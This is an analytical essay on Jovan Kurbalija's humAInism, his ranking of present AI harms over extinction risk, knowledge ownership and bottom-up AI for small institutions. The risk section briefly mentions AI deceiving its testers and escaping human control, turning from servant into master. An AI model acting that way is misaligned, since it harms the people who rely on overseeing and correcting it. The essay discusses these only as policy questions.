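# Jovan Kurbalija on AI: humAInism, ownership of knowledge and existential risk

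## Who Kurbalija is and what he means by humAInism

Jovan Kurbalija is the founder and director of DiploFoundation (Diplo), a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats, many of them from small and developing states. He also heads the Geneva Internet Platform, a Diplo project that follows digital policy in Geneva's international organisations. Since 2019 he has argued, under the name humAInism, that policy on artificial intelligence (AI) should keep the human being at the centre of society and start from human dignity and the question of who owns human knowledge. He also thinks the danger of AI wiping out humanity has had too much attention compared with harms already under way. On this he disagrees with people who want governments to concentrate on severe risks from the most capable models.

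Kurbalija came to AI through law. In 1992 he wrote a master's thesis on international law and expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules such as "if a state does this, then that follows". He recalled the thesis in Digital Watch's *WS #78 Intelligent machines and society* (2024), the transcript of a workshop at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. He has attended the IGF since its first edition. Internet governance became his main field, and Diplo taught it to diplomats. Diplo now helps them negotiate over AI, he told the Geneva broadcaster Léman Bleu in an interview reported in Digital Watch's *Kurbalija*, on Diplo's news and analysis site. According to the same report, negotiators in Geneva deal with nearly 50 separate digital issues, from cybersecurity to e-commerce. A foreign ministry with a handful of staff cannot follow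 them all, which helps to explain why one of the first uses he proposed for AI was tracking policy.

### The 2019 project

He presented humAInism at the IGF on 27 November 2019, three years before ChatGPT, as a project that would launch early in 2020. Andrej Škrinjarić, a linguist at Diplo, wrote up the session in Digital Watch's *HumAInism project* (2019). Kurbalija complained that people talked about AI as either a utopia or a catastrophe, and that their value systems took over the discussion before it reached any decision. He wanted to bring AI itself to the table.

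The project had two pillars. Under the first, AI would help people manage the complexity of rules on AI, and humans would make the final decisions. Under the second, which was much more ambitious, technology companies would feed as much human knowledge as possible into neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, and see what guidelines the networks produced. Kurbalija hoped the result would be "a new social contract" for the digital age, a term from political philosophy for the agreement among the governed that makes rule legitimate. He allotted about six months to this first stage, after which social scientists would debate the networks' formulations. At the end of the session, he asked everyone in the room to name three books to feed into the networks.

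Many cultures pass on their knowledge by word of mouth, so a network that learned only from texts would draft a contract for the literate. Diplo planned to find partners who would put oral knowledge into writing. That would have helped, but somebody would still have had to choose which elders to record and what to leave out of the transcript.

The audience saw the same weakness in the written part and asked how the project would stay objective in choosing its material. Kurbalija answered that universal objectivity cannot be achieved and that the project would rely on transparency and explainability instead. Relying on transparency is sound, because critics can challenge the reading list if Diplo publishes it. But the technology could not fully deliver explainability, since a neural network does not show which book led it to which clause. Others asked what would happen if the result was not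 what was wanted. Kurbalija agreed that this was possible and said the attempt would still clarify many issues and show what AI could do at that point.

No such contract seems to have appeared, though a draft may exist that was not widely circulated. When Diplo described humAInism in 2026, it presented a method of research and training and did not mention machine-made text. Another group, AI World Society, published *Social Contract for the AI Age* in September 2020 under the names of Michael Dukakis, the former governor of Massachusetts, Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, the former president of Latvia, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, among others. Today any large chatbot will write a social contract on request within a minute. The questions the audience raised in 2019, about whose knowledge went in and who chose it, would also apply to such a contract.

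Petru Dumitriu, a Romanian diplomat and senior fellow of Diplo, responded to the initiative in *Artificial intelligence (AI) and the human condition*. He called it wise but questioned whether a social contract was the right instrument. He would first redefine the human condition because, in his view, people who put AI on a pedestal are gladly agreeing to hand human functions over to it. He listed abilities that might wither: learning languages, knowing the multiplication table, remembering things and finding one's way. He had once seen someone use satellite navigation to find the toilets in an airport. He also foresaw a society split between a minority who write code and a majority who depend on them. He wanted policy to study a technology's dangers before advertising its benefits, which nobody had done with dynamite or atomic energy. He worried less about a rebellion of machines, which he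 assumed "good faith programming" could prevent, than about abuse by the people who hold the new power.

HumAInism ended up closer to Dumitriu's worry about the human condition than to the neural networks. In his later talks, Kurbalija says little about machine-drafted contracts and a great deal about what remains of human beings when machines do more of their thinking.

### The Geneva thinkers

Dumitriu pointed out that the old social contract, Jean-Jacques Rousseau's, also came from Geneva. Kurbalija emphasizes this connection. He uses the name "EspriTech de Genève", a play on the French for "spirit of Geneva", for a line of writers with ties to the city whose questions he considers still relevant in the digital age. He also used it as the title of a study in Diplo's *Geneva Digital Atlas*.

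Rousseau matters most to the argument. In 2012, for Rousseau's 300th birthday, Kurbalija asked what the philosopher would have advised the internet's leaders, and the Geneva Internet Platform's *Historical and Philosophical Tour* includes an excerpt from his answer. He thought Rousseau would have disliked an internet run by either a technical elite or governments. The core of a social contract is the process in which citizens debate and decide, which takes far more than an occasional vote. Rousseau would also have worried about the number of people involved, because he had in mind a society the size of Geneva and the internet then had two billion users. Each of them would need what Kurbalija called "civic skills" and continuing education.

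This sits awkwardly with the 2019 project, because a contract that a neural network drafts from a library skips the part Kurbalija had called the core. He did plan for people to argue over the draft afterwards, and the request for three books was a small gesture towards participation, but consulting people on a finished text falls short of Rousseau's idea. His later use of Rousseau fits better. *Birth of Jean-Jacques Rousseau*, a Digital Watch excerpt from the EspriTech study, contrasts him with Thomas Hobbes, whose citizens give up their natural rights to a sovereign in return for safety. Digital sovereignty usually means state control of networks and data. Kurbalija argues that, on Rousseau's principles, it should rest on each person's right to control their own data and digital assets, and he develops his case about the ownership of knowledge from this argument.

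Kurbalija relies less on the other Genevans. Mary Shelley began *Frankenstein* at the Villa Diodati in June 1816, and he takes from her the question of how far technology may go in changing core human features. Jorge Luis Borges, who spent his last years in the city, supplies the image of an endless library in which readers search for meaning. Charles Bonnet, an eighteenth-century naturalist and lawyer, stands for thinking across disciplines. Kurbalija also suggests that Bonnet's mathematics of how leaves grow around a stem might inspire a formula for dealing with AI, though it is hard to see how a regulator could use this. The link to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure is also weak. The Geneva Internet Platform presents his work as a basis of modern language processing and names Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence as the connection between the two, but Turing's paper does not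 mention Saussure.

The canon has since grown well beyond one city. At the 2024 workshop, Kurbalija said that Diplo was gathering a small group of philosophers and wanted to draw on Arab, Confucian, Buddhist, Christian and African Ubuntu thought. He hoped to ask Jostein Gaarder, who wrote *Sophie's World*, a Norwegian novel that teaches the history of philosophy, how he would write the book today.

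### From a project to an outlook

The word humAInism was once the name of a project, but Diplo came to use it more broadly. A Diplo blog post uses it as the organisation's own term for "human-centric AI". The page that became Digital Watch's *2027 Geneva AI Summit* describes it as Diplo's "holistic approach to AI", pursued through research, training, events, software and the arts. Diplo's *AI Summit in Geneva*, from February 2026, calls it a methodology that sets AI in a wider context of art, sociology and philosophy.

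The change makes humAInism harder to assess. Anyone could check whether the 2019 project had produced the text it promised, but nobody can check a holistic approach like that, and hardly anyone at a conference would openly oppose human-centred AI. Diplo itself observed in the February 2026 article that almost every speech on AI at the UN, at Davos and at the summit in India included the statement that AI must serve humanity, and warned that repetition could turn a real concern into a truism. It asked the 2027 summit in Geneva to give the phrase concrete meaning. Its own suggestion, that Switzerland share its long experience of human-centred politics, education and social care, did little to make the phrase more concrete.

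Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI, in May 2026. Geneva Internet Platform's *Magninifica humanitas* (2026) adapts Kurbalija's analysis of it. Kurbalija praises the Pope for returning to what he calls humanity's "operating system", the moral traditions that put human life and dignity at the core, and for rejecting the idea that people are there to be "optimised" like technologies. He also endorses the demand that AI governance begin with dignity and the common good, and that the communities a system affects be able to shape and correct it.

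This gives three tests for any AI policy: whether it protects life, protects dignity, and helps people to realise their potential. The first two are explicit in the analysis. The third is implied more than stated, in the call for AI as an "enabling tool for humanity" and in Diplo's wish to see technology serve citizens and their communities. The tests do rule some things out. An accurate and profitable profiling system may still fail on dignity, because it treats people as data points. The tests help less when they conflict, for example if a medical model saves lives but its makers trained it on a community's knowledge without asking. The test of life alone also does not justify putting present harms ahead of extinction, since extinction would be the plainest way to fail it. Kurbalija needs a separate argument for that ranking, about which dangers are real and near.

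### The right to be humanly imperfect

His most distinctive proposal is a "right to be humanly imperfect", by which he means a right not to be optimised. *Biases about biases*, a set of Diplo slides on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, defines it as a right people should keep even where it is "not economically optimal and efficient". The slides divide it into rights to remain "natural", to disconnect, to be anonymous and to be employed over machines. At the 2024 workshop, Kurbalija added the rights to be lazy, to make mistakes and not to be "hacked biologically".

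His argument is partly historical. He told the workshop that humanity made its breakthroughs when it was lazy. The ancient Greeks, he said, had time to stroll in parks and think about philosophy, and the British had time to invent football and tennis. He also conceded that other people were working for those elites. The concession matters more than he allowed, because it means that idleness has always depended on other people's work, and anyone proposing a right to it needs to explain whose work would support it now.

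The items on the list also differ widely. French law has recognised a right to disconnect from work since 2017, and privacy law already gives anonymity some protection. A right to be employed over machines goes much further, because employers, customers or taxpayers would have to pay for the less efficient worker, and Kurbalija did not say which. The right to make mistakes also needs a limit when the mistake harms someone else, since few patients would grant that right to a surgeon if a machine made fewer errors.

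Kurbalija's idea of a right to be imperfect has met with puzzlement. He says people at the UN Human Rights Council look at him as if he came from another planet, and the IGF's organisers turned down a workshop he proposed on the subject. In 2024 he offered his audience a bet that within five years the forum would hold at least one session on whether people have such a right. Diplo had already run a session with the phrase in its title at the 2023 forum, as Digital Watch's *Bottom-up AI and the Right to be Humanly Imperfect* (2023) describes, and it took the same title to an UNCTAD conference that December. In a sense, then, he had already won. But both were Diplo's own events, so the bet is still open if it requires somebody else to take up the idea.

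### The complaint about ethics and bias

At the 2024 workshop, Kurbalija also gave his fullest criticism of how conferences discuss AI. He said anyone can generate the typical speech: "Mix of bias, mix of ethics." He counted more than 1,200 guidelines and standards on AI ethics and thought the subject was losing all context. He described a conference where eight or nine opening speakers gave much the same speech. When Diplo analysed the texts, it found patterns typical of ChatGPT. Another organisation had circulated a strategy of some 120 pages with the references to ChatGPT still in it.

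He thinks such talk leaves out what happens to human knowledge, identity and agency. Sorina Teleanu, Diplo's director of knowledge, raised most of the questions. She asked whether people who let AI write their messages will still sound human in 10 or 20 years, and whether they are making conscious choices when they use it. She also asked whether humans should compete with machines on efficiency at all, and why developers want machines that resemble people when octopuses, fungi and forests offer other models of intelligence. She also reported that Diplo had read the privacy policies of eight or nine neurotechnology companies that exhibited at a UN summit on AI, and only one mentioned the processing of brain data.

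Kurbalija said that ethics and bias are important, but he objected to the standard debate on two grounds that are hard to reconcile. He finds it too shallow, because it avoids the question of what it means to be human, and also too abstract. "I love philosophy, but philosophy should be practical", he told a participant from Bangladesh who had asked who ought to teach AI ethics. He proposed an apprenticeship in which people build their own chatbots and learn from them which biases are tolerable, which are illegal and which do harm. For the rest he relied on ordinary liability. If Diplo's chatbot harms somebody, Diplo's director is responsible, on a principle he traced back to Hammurabi. That principle works well for a foundation with one chatbot and a known director, but it is of little use for identity or agency, where the loss may be gradual and no single act gives anyone grounds to sue.

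Tapani Tarvainen of Electronic Frontier Finland asked during the session why a machine that became as good as people in every way would not count as human and have human rights. An outlook that puts the human being at the centre should have an answer. Kurbalija replied, warning that he was simplifying, that humans hold the power and have decided to run the world by their own rules, which machines must follow. He then turned to the medieval philosopher Ibn Sina, who imagined a man floating in the air without any sensation and asked whether he would still know that he existed. Neither reply explains why humans should be at the centre, beyond the fact that they are in charge for now.

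## What he says about AI risk

In *How can we deal with AI risks?*, a short article from November 2023, Kurbalija explained why he thinks there is an "oversized focus" on risks from future AI. He asked whether it was keeping people from dealing with existing problems. A week before the article was published, the British government had hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies discussed the dangers of the most advanced models.

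### Three classes of risk

Kurbalija sorted the risks into three classes by how soon they might arrive and how well people understand them. He borrowed the labels from a remark that Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made famous in 2002.

Kurbalija called the short-term risks "known knowns". His examples were job losses, threats to personal data and intellectual property, loss of human agency, mass-produced fake text, video and sound, misuse of AI in education, and new cybersecurity threats. He thought people were familiar with most of these and that regulators could often use the tools they already had, though they would need to make a more concerted effort.

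The mid-term risks are "known unknowns", which people can see coming without being sure how bad they will be. His only example was that a few big companies might come to control all AI knowledge, as they already control people's data, and then make the decisions in business, private life and politics. He compared this to George Orwell's fiction and said it could happen within 5 to 10 years, between late 2028 and late 2033. He proposed countering this with antitrust, competition, data protection and intellectual property law, provided that governments first acknowledge the risk and decide to act.

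He called the long-term risks "unknown unknowns" and "the scary sci-fi stuff". AI might turn from servant into master and threaten humanity's survival. He offered no separate remedy for these risks, but recommended the full range of existing regulatory tools for all AI risks, including two that governments use for the uncertainties of climate change. One is scenario building, in which planners describe several possible futures and test their policies against each. The other is the precautionary principle, which in its best-known form holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay in preventing serious or irreversible damage. He expected difficult trade-offs and wanted governments to keep revising them as AI developed.

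The labels fit the risks badly. Strictly speaking, an unknown unknown is a danger nobody has thought of, but people have been describing for decades how machines might escape human control. That makes extinction a known unknown. The difference matters because researchers can investigate a danger they can name, for example by testing whether a model deceives its testers. Kurbalija also places risks further off the less people understand them, although a poorly understood danger can be close.

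His mid-term forecast has more support, though scholars disagree about it. Some economists and antitrust scholars think AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a leading model is expensive, but answering each question costs little. A company with more users also collects more training data, which improves its models and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the idea that AI is a natural monopoly in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. The dispute also affects Kurbalija's remedy. Breaking up a natural monopoly tends to raise costs, so governments usually regulate its prices and terms instead. Antitrust law would therefore work best if Goldstein and Salib are right, but then the monopoly he fears is also less likely to form.

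### The Bletchley Declaration

Kurbalija's only example of the imbalance was the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed to at the summit. He wrote that it focused heavily on long-term risks, mentioned short-term ones "only in passing" and left out mid-term ones.

He was right about the mid-term risks, at least as he defined them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, contains nothing about monopolies, competition or a few companies controlling knowledge. The signatories did want to bridge the digital divide and help developing countries build AI capacity, but that could widen access to AI without changing who controls it.

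His claim about short-term risks was exaggerated. Before they turned to advanced models, the governments noted that AI was already in use in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They listed concerns including fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias, privacy and data protection, and added the danger of manipulated or deceptive content. They called all of these "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". This covers a good part of Kurbalija's list, but the signatories mentioned employment without mentioning job losses, and they left out intellectual property.

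His description of the rest as long-term is also doubtful. The governments did not use the word "extinction". They wrote about "frontier" AI, which they defined as highly capable models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so they included models already in use. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation, and Kurbalija had classed cyberattacks and fakes as short-term risks. The governments did mention "unintended issues of control" and the potential for catastrophic harm, which come closer to his fear of a servant turned master, but they did not say when either might happen.

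The criticism is more convincing when applied to what the governments undertook to do. Their agenda had two items, both under the heading of frontier AI: a shared scientific understanding of AI safety risks and national policies to deal with them. They also promised to support an international research network on frontier safety. They welcomed work under way elsewhere on everyday harms but made no comparable plan for them.

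The summit's purpose largely explains this. Britain had convened it to find next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the hosts had defined the scope precisely, but it judged that the meeting had pushed long-term risks to the forefront, so Kurbalija was not alone in his impression. His objection is to the choice of subject. Diplo's own newsletter, Digital Watch, was more positive about the summit that week, reporting a "landmark commitment" to test frontier models before their public release.

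### His answer on superintelligence

Kurbalija returned to the subject on 8 January 2026, in Diplo's annual forecast webinar, and Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026) includes the transcript. He organised the forecast around ten topics, from technology to the environment. Extinction does not appear in the written summary of these topics in Digital Watch's *Weekly #244 Looking ahead* (2026). Under security, the danger he highlighted was the growing number of connections between organisations' software and outside AI models. Each connection could give attackers a way in, and Diplo alone had close to 500.

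Superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most fields, came up only near the end, when the moderator read out audience questions. Listeners asked whether it was a real possibility and whether a private elite that owned AI could override everyone else's wishes. Kurbalija said he loved discussing such things as philosophy but did not think the discussion was important, and he compared it to distracting a crying baby. He said of superintelligence, "I don't know, and I'm a bit skeptical, but okay, there could be." He also said "I don't know" about extinction. He wanted to deal first with what was already happening and to keep extinction "on the radar", though not in the way the global media present it. He said the main issue was "if we are going to be ruled by people who own and develop AI".

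Kurbalija disputes how much priority the risk should have and how the media present it, but he does not deny that it exists. He also thinks the media's presentation has had political effects. Earlier in the webinar he cited an Ipsos survey in which only 38% of Americans were enthusiastic about AI, against about 80% of people in China. He gave the doomsday scenarios of the previous two or three years as one reason for the difference, but did not say how much of it they explained.

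His position had hardened since 2023. In the article he had asked policymakers to address all three classes of risk and warned only against concentrating on one. By 2026 he was calling a discussion of the third class unimportant, perhaps partly because he believed large language models were already hitting a plateau, where more chips would no longer bring better answers. Keeping a risk on the radar could still involve a lot of work, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities and collecting reports of incidents. Kurbalija did not say what he meant by this, and his own forecast did not include the risk.

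### The argument behind the ranking

He has not set out his reasoning step by step, but the article and the webinar together suggest an argument along these lines:

1. AI is certainly doing harm now, whereas extinction is only a possibility.
2. Attention is limited, so time spent on extinction is time taken from present harms.
3. Existing law can act on present harms straight away.
4. Power over AI lies with its owners, who are therefore a likelier threat than the machines.

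If all this is true, governments should deal with present harms and ownership first and keep an eye on extinction.

To support the claim about present harms, Kurbalija told the webinar that students have ChatGPT write their essays and no longer develop critical thinking, and that programmers are among the first to see their own work automated. These examples show that harm is occurring, but not how much. He also weakened the second example by saying that companies often use AI as "a good excuse" for job cuts that have other causes. If so, at least some of the job losses he lists may not be due to AI.

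He assumes, without arguing for it, that attention is limited. The comparison with the baby works only if talk of superintelligence draws people away from other problems. Others who share his ranking have stated the assumption more openly. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a Brookings Institution commentary, argues for tackling urgent harms first partly because researchers have fewer resources. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on fast.ai, argues that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and compares AI with the pandemic, the danger of nuclear war over Ukraine and climate change. This is a reason to rank risks by urgency, but it does not show that worrying about one leads governments to neglect another. At Bletchley, governments put both kinds of risk in the same document, though they planned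 work on only one.

The law may have the opposite imbalance. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, says that existing regulatory initiatives address consumer safety, cybersecurity, data protection and privacy but not the threat of extinction. Kurbalija could still be right, because his complaint was about public debate rather than regulation. But if both are right, public attention to extinction has not stopped regulators from addressing present harms.

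Kurbalija names plausible tools to support his claim about existing law but does not show that they work, and in the webinar he gave a good example of their failing. A man in Serbia had built his business on YouTube, which removed his channel and ignored him. Kurbalija thought no government except the American or Chinese could have helped the man, and he expected no major improvement in 2026. Small states may have the right laws and still have no leverage over a foreign company.

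The point about existing law can also count against his ranking. If courts and regulators already have the tools to deal with fakes and misused data, the remaining work is mostly enforcement. New thinking would then be worth more where no tools exist, which by his own account is at the far end of his scale. To defend the ranking, he would have to show that present harms need new political attention as well as existing law. He hints at this when he mentions more concerted efforts, but he doesn't explain it.

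Kurbalija argues most fully for the claim about owners. He told the webinar that the AI bubble was too big to burst all at once, because pension funds and much of the economy depended on it. He expected many small bursts instead, with the biggest companies absorbing the start-ups that failed. He also said that AI was becoming a commodity, with thousands of language models to choose from. It is hard to rule people through something they can get anywhere, so these claims are consistent only if the companies' power comes from the knowledge people feed into their systems rather than from the models, which is what he believes.

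The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) develops a stronger version of the fear in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He also thinks talk of malicious superintelligence has overshadowed the political and economic dangers. In his scenario, AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. But he calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and it depends on AI reaching human level. Anyone who uses the scenario to argue against talk of superintelligence therefore has to take very capable machines seriously first.

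Some people fear both AI itself and the power of those who own it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who warns of catastrophe, counts the concentration of power and capital in a small group among AI's harms in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. Kurbalija's contrast between being ruled by AI and being ruled by its owners also assumes that the owners will stay in control of it, which people who worry about extinction doubt.

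### A similar case from AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin and Zurich, holds much the same position and defends it in more detail. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but object to making superintelligence the sole focus. Unlike Kurbalija, they give a reason why concern about long-term risks might compete with concern about present harms. Longtermists, who think the effects of present choices on the far future should dominate decisions, multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people. No present harm can match the result, so human rights violations become negligible by comparison. Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities come from expert opinion about events without precedent, so the calculations are less exact than they look.

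This is a good objection to that way of calculating, but it doesn't apply to people who fear that AI could kill people now alive, because the weight of that fear doesn't depend on future generations. Loi and colleagues' other argument suits Kurbalija better. Rights violations may erode democracy, a weakened democracy may lose the ability to coordinate, and without coordination a society may fail to stop a catastrophe. On this account, work on present harms also helps prevent extinction. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that more empirical research is needed to support their claim that longtermists underrate such long causal chains.

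### The trouble with precaution

Kurbalija's ranking is hard to reconcile with the precautionary principle he recommended in 2023. Governments developed the principle for cases in which the harm would be severe and the science is unsettled, and it usually favours acting before the evidence is complete. Extinction is as severe and irreversible as a harm can be, and Kurbalija says he does not know whether the risk exists. The principle is meant for this kind of uncertainty, yet he treats it as a reason to rank the risk lower. The harms he would rather tackle need precaution less because, by his own account, they are already known.

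Kurbalija could reply that control of human knowledge by a few companies might also be very hard to reverse, so precaution would apply to his mid-term risk as well. Many versions of the precautionary principle also require some credible evidence of danger and measures in proportion to it, which would rule out halting all AI research because of a mere possibility. They would still allow less drastic steps, such as testing the most capable models before release, which Diplo's newsletter welcomed after Bletchley. Kurbalija did not name a step against extinction that he would support on precautionary grounds in either the article or the webinar.

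## Who owns human knowledge, and the case for bottom-up AI

Kurbalija thinks the companies that own AI draw their power from other people's knowledge, which he distinguishes from data. In the January 2026 webinar that Digital Watch transcribed, he said data are "just ingredients" from which people make knowledge: insights, reflections and ways of framing a problem. His example was the webinar itself, where somebody seemed to have switched on an AI summariser. He pointed out that it was capturing the discussion's insights, and perhaps some wisdom, as well as data.

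The law treats data and knowledge differently. Data protection rules cover information about identifiable people, such as a recording of named speakers. If a summary of the meeting drops the names and keeps only the arguments, it is usually no longer personal data, though the arguments may be the most valuable part of the meeting. Kurbalija wanted "knowledge" to become the keyword of governance debates in 2026.

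### From a summary to "techno-slavery"

He fears a process that starts with convenience. People let a chatbot or a summariser handle their meetings, essays and reports, and the tool's owner captures what passes through it. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he told the 2024 IGF workshop that anyone who interacts with ChatGPT is also training the model. As more institutions use these tools, a few platforms, mainly American and Chinese, come to hold their knowledge, which is the mid-term monopoly he predicted in 2023. Eventually people cannot decide much without those platforms. When the webinar's moderator asked him about "techno-feudalism", he said the risk was really "techno-slavery". He argued that feudal peasants still had some agency, whereas slavery means "not having the right to make a choice". He added that he did not want to be alarmist.

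Whether a company captures anything depends largely on the contract. In August 2023, after an outcry over its terms of service, Zoom, the video service he mentioned, promised not to train AI on customers' audio, video or chats. OpenAI has trained on conversations with the consumer version of ChatGPT unless users opt out, but has excluded business customers' conversations by default. A ministry with a proper contract gives away much less than one whose staff paste drafts into free accounts, though in both cases the text is stored on another company's servers.

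Captured knowledge also differs from stolen land because the original holder still has it. A ministry that hands over its analysis of a fisheries dispute loses secrecy, which matters a great deal in a negotiation. Over time it may also lose the skill of writing such analyses, if its diplomats leave that work to a machine. Kurbalija's example of students who no longer write their own essays concerns this loss of skill, which a ministry could suffer just as badly with its own machine.

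The word "slavery" is too strong for any of this. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines it as exercising powers of ownership over a person. A ministry that cannot easily leave its supplier faces lock-in, a familiar commercial problem that is much less serious than slavery.

### What the law gives the owners

Copyright offers less help than talk of owning knowledge suggests, because it protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property expressly excludes ideas, procedures and methods of operation. Over Christmas 2025, Kurbalija analysed his own writing and found that he used three to four thousand words and about 30 ways of framing issues. Copyright covers his articles, but a company that trained a model to frame issues in those 30 ways, without reproducing his sentences, would take nothing he legally owns.

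American courts have given mixed answers even on whether copyrighted text may be used to train AI. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, published by The Rio Times in November 2026, describes the main cases, which depend on fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival legal database. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its ruling does not settle the question for chatbots. In June 2025 two federal judges in California had found fair use for AI companies, though one of them warned that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, separately agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final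 approval in July 2026. The payment concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books and did not set a general price for training on them.

The ROSS case should worry small builders. ROSS was a start-up that made a specialised tool from texts a bigger company had edited, so anyone who follows Kurbalija's advice needs to be sure the texts are their own.

Changing the law to treat ways of thinking as property would be a mistake. Diplo, which teaches diplomats other people's ideas, would soon have to pay for them, and rich companies could buy up the most useful ones. Trade secret and confidentiality law protects some knowledge, but only while its holder keeps it secret, and a contract binds only those who sign it. These limits support Kurbalija's practical advice better than his talk of ownership does, because if nobody can reclaim a way of thinking once it is out, it makes sense to be careful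 about handing it over.

### How bottom-up AI works

Bottom-up AI is Kurbalija's name for AI that a person, organisation or community builds from its own knowledge and runs under its own control. He calls it "technically feasible, financially affordable, and ethically desirable".

The builder starts with a small open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Development Gateway (2026), a non-profit organisation, notes that a chatbot built on such a model can work on a laptop with no internet connection. Kurbalija thinks a small model is enough for most jobs, because everyday office work uses a limited vocabulary and familiar patterns of decision. Digital Watch's *Why smaller AI models may be the smarter choice* summarises his argument that a frontier model is far more powerful than such work requires, and that its owner may benefit more than the user does.

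The organisation then adds its own texts. Diplo's system draws on more than 20 years of articles, blog posts and internal annotations, according to a Diplo staff member's post. The annotations matter because they record what experienced people noticed in a text. At an UNCTAD conference in December 2023, Kurbalija urged foreign ministries to use this approach to preserve how they solve problems. Another speaker, Yung-Hsuan Wu, warned that an institution that relies on a commercial tool to highlight its texts lets others decide what is important, according to Digital Watch's summary.

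Retrieval-augmented generation connects the texts to the language model. A program cuts the texts into passages and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When somebody asks a question, the program turns that into a vector too and finds the passages whose vectors are closest to it in direction. It gives those passages to the model, which writes an answer from them. Staff can add a report in the morning and ask about it in the afternoon without retraining the model.

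The program also records which passages it fetched, so it can link an answer to its sources. Kurbalija insists on these links, for precision and for fairness to whoever had the idea. At the 2024 workshop he asked Diplo's chatbot what AI governance should be, and it answered from that week's sessions, with speakers' names and links to the transcripts. He said OpenAI and Google could do the same and had no technical excuse. He is right about passages that a chatbot looks up, but what a model learned in training is much harder to trace because it is spread over billions of parameters. This is also true of the model inside Diplo's system. A link also shows only that the program fetched a passage, so readers still have to check that the answer follows from it.

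Staff learn all this by building their own AI tools. Diplo's AI Apprenticeship takes its method from Swiss vocational training, and Kurbalija says participants make their first AI agent in five minutes and then need at least two months to make a good one. Diplo's *AI Apprenticeship online course* (2025) describes eight weeks of study, at four to six hours a week, in which participants collect texts, write instructions, build a chatbot and correct its answers. The fee was €990, with partial scholarships for applicants from developing countries. Digital Watch's *AI apprenticeships and short courses advance online learning* reports that Diplo ran the course three times in 2025, once for international organisations in Geneva. Participants from the Swiss foreign ministry and the World Health Organization have praised it, though the number of their chatbots still in use would be a better measure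 of its success.

Kurbalija wants common standards so that people can move their AI from one platform to another. He fears they will otherwise get stuck, as they did with social media. When the moderator asked whether the apprentices' own AIs were interoperable, he said that they were, within Diplo's system, but that Diplo could not impose standards on OpenAI.

### A small foreign ministry

Suppose a foreign ministry with 40 diplomats is preparing for talks on fishing rights, and its archive holds 20,000 reports of about 1,000 words each. Splitting the reports into 300-word passages and storing each passage as a vector produces about 67,000 vectors. At 1,000 numbers per vector, they need less than 300 megabytes. A model with eight billion parameters, at four bits each, needs about four gigabytes. The whole system fits on a good laptop, so Kurbalija is right that a small ministry can afford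 one. A diplomat can ask the system what the country conceded on quotas in earlier rounds and get a half-page answer with links to the original reports, without sending any data abroad.

The ministry would still depend on other people for a good deal:

| Part of the system | What the ministry controls | What depends on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reports, annotations and the index of passages | Other delegations' summaries of shared meetings |
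| Model | The copy it has downloaded | The training of that model and of any successor |
| Equipment | Its own laptop or server | Chips and spare parts |
| Upkeep | One or two trained members of staff | Security fixes and new software |
| Everyday tools | Rules on what staff may enter | Video calls, email and translation |

Moving to another supplier would also take some work. The reports are ordinary text and can be moved to any system, but a different program for making vectors would produce different numbers, so the ministry would have to index the archive again.

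The ministry can use contracts to set terms for the services it cannot run itself. *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), reports that people consulted in Trinidad and Tobago recommended setting clear expectations for technology suppliers without waiting for legislation. A contract could forbid the supplier to train AI on the ministry's texts and require it to return them in a usable format. The ministry also has to decide which services must keep working during an outage and which data should stay local by default, two of the questions in UNDP's *Why the future of AI is also local*.

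Diplo has gone further than most organisations but has not escaped this dependence. In 2024 Kurbalija told the workshop that everything Diplo used, from language models to applications, was open source. Diplo has nearly 500 connections to outside AI tools, so he may have meant only the system that was reporting on the forum. In the post on the apprenticeship, the staff member describes polishing a paragraph with Google's Gemini because it was easier than using Diplo's system, and admits that this gave away some of their knowledge. If people who believe in bottom-up AI do this, busy diplomats will do it more often.

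### Whether small models are enough

Falling prices help Kurbalija's case. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, the cost had fallen 750-fold to 0.04 cents, a much steeper drop than the average. A cheap model is now good enough for many users. Appealing a parking ticket, for example, doesn't take "Nobel scientist intelligence", as the newsletter writer Azeem Azhar told Fast Company Middle East.

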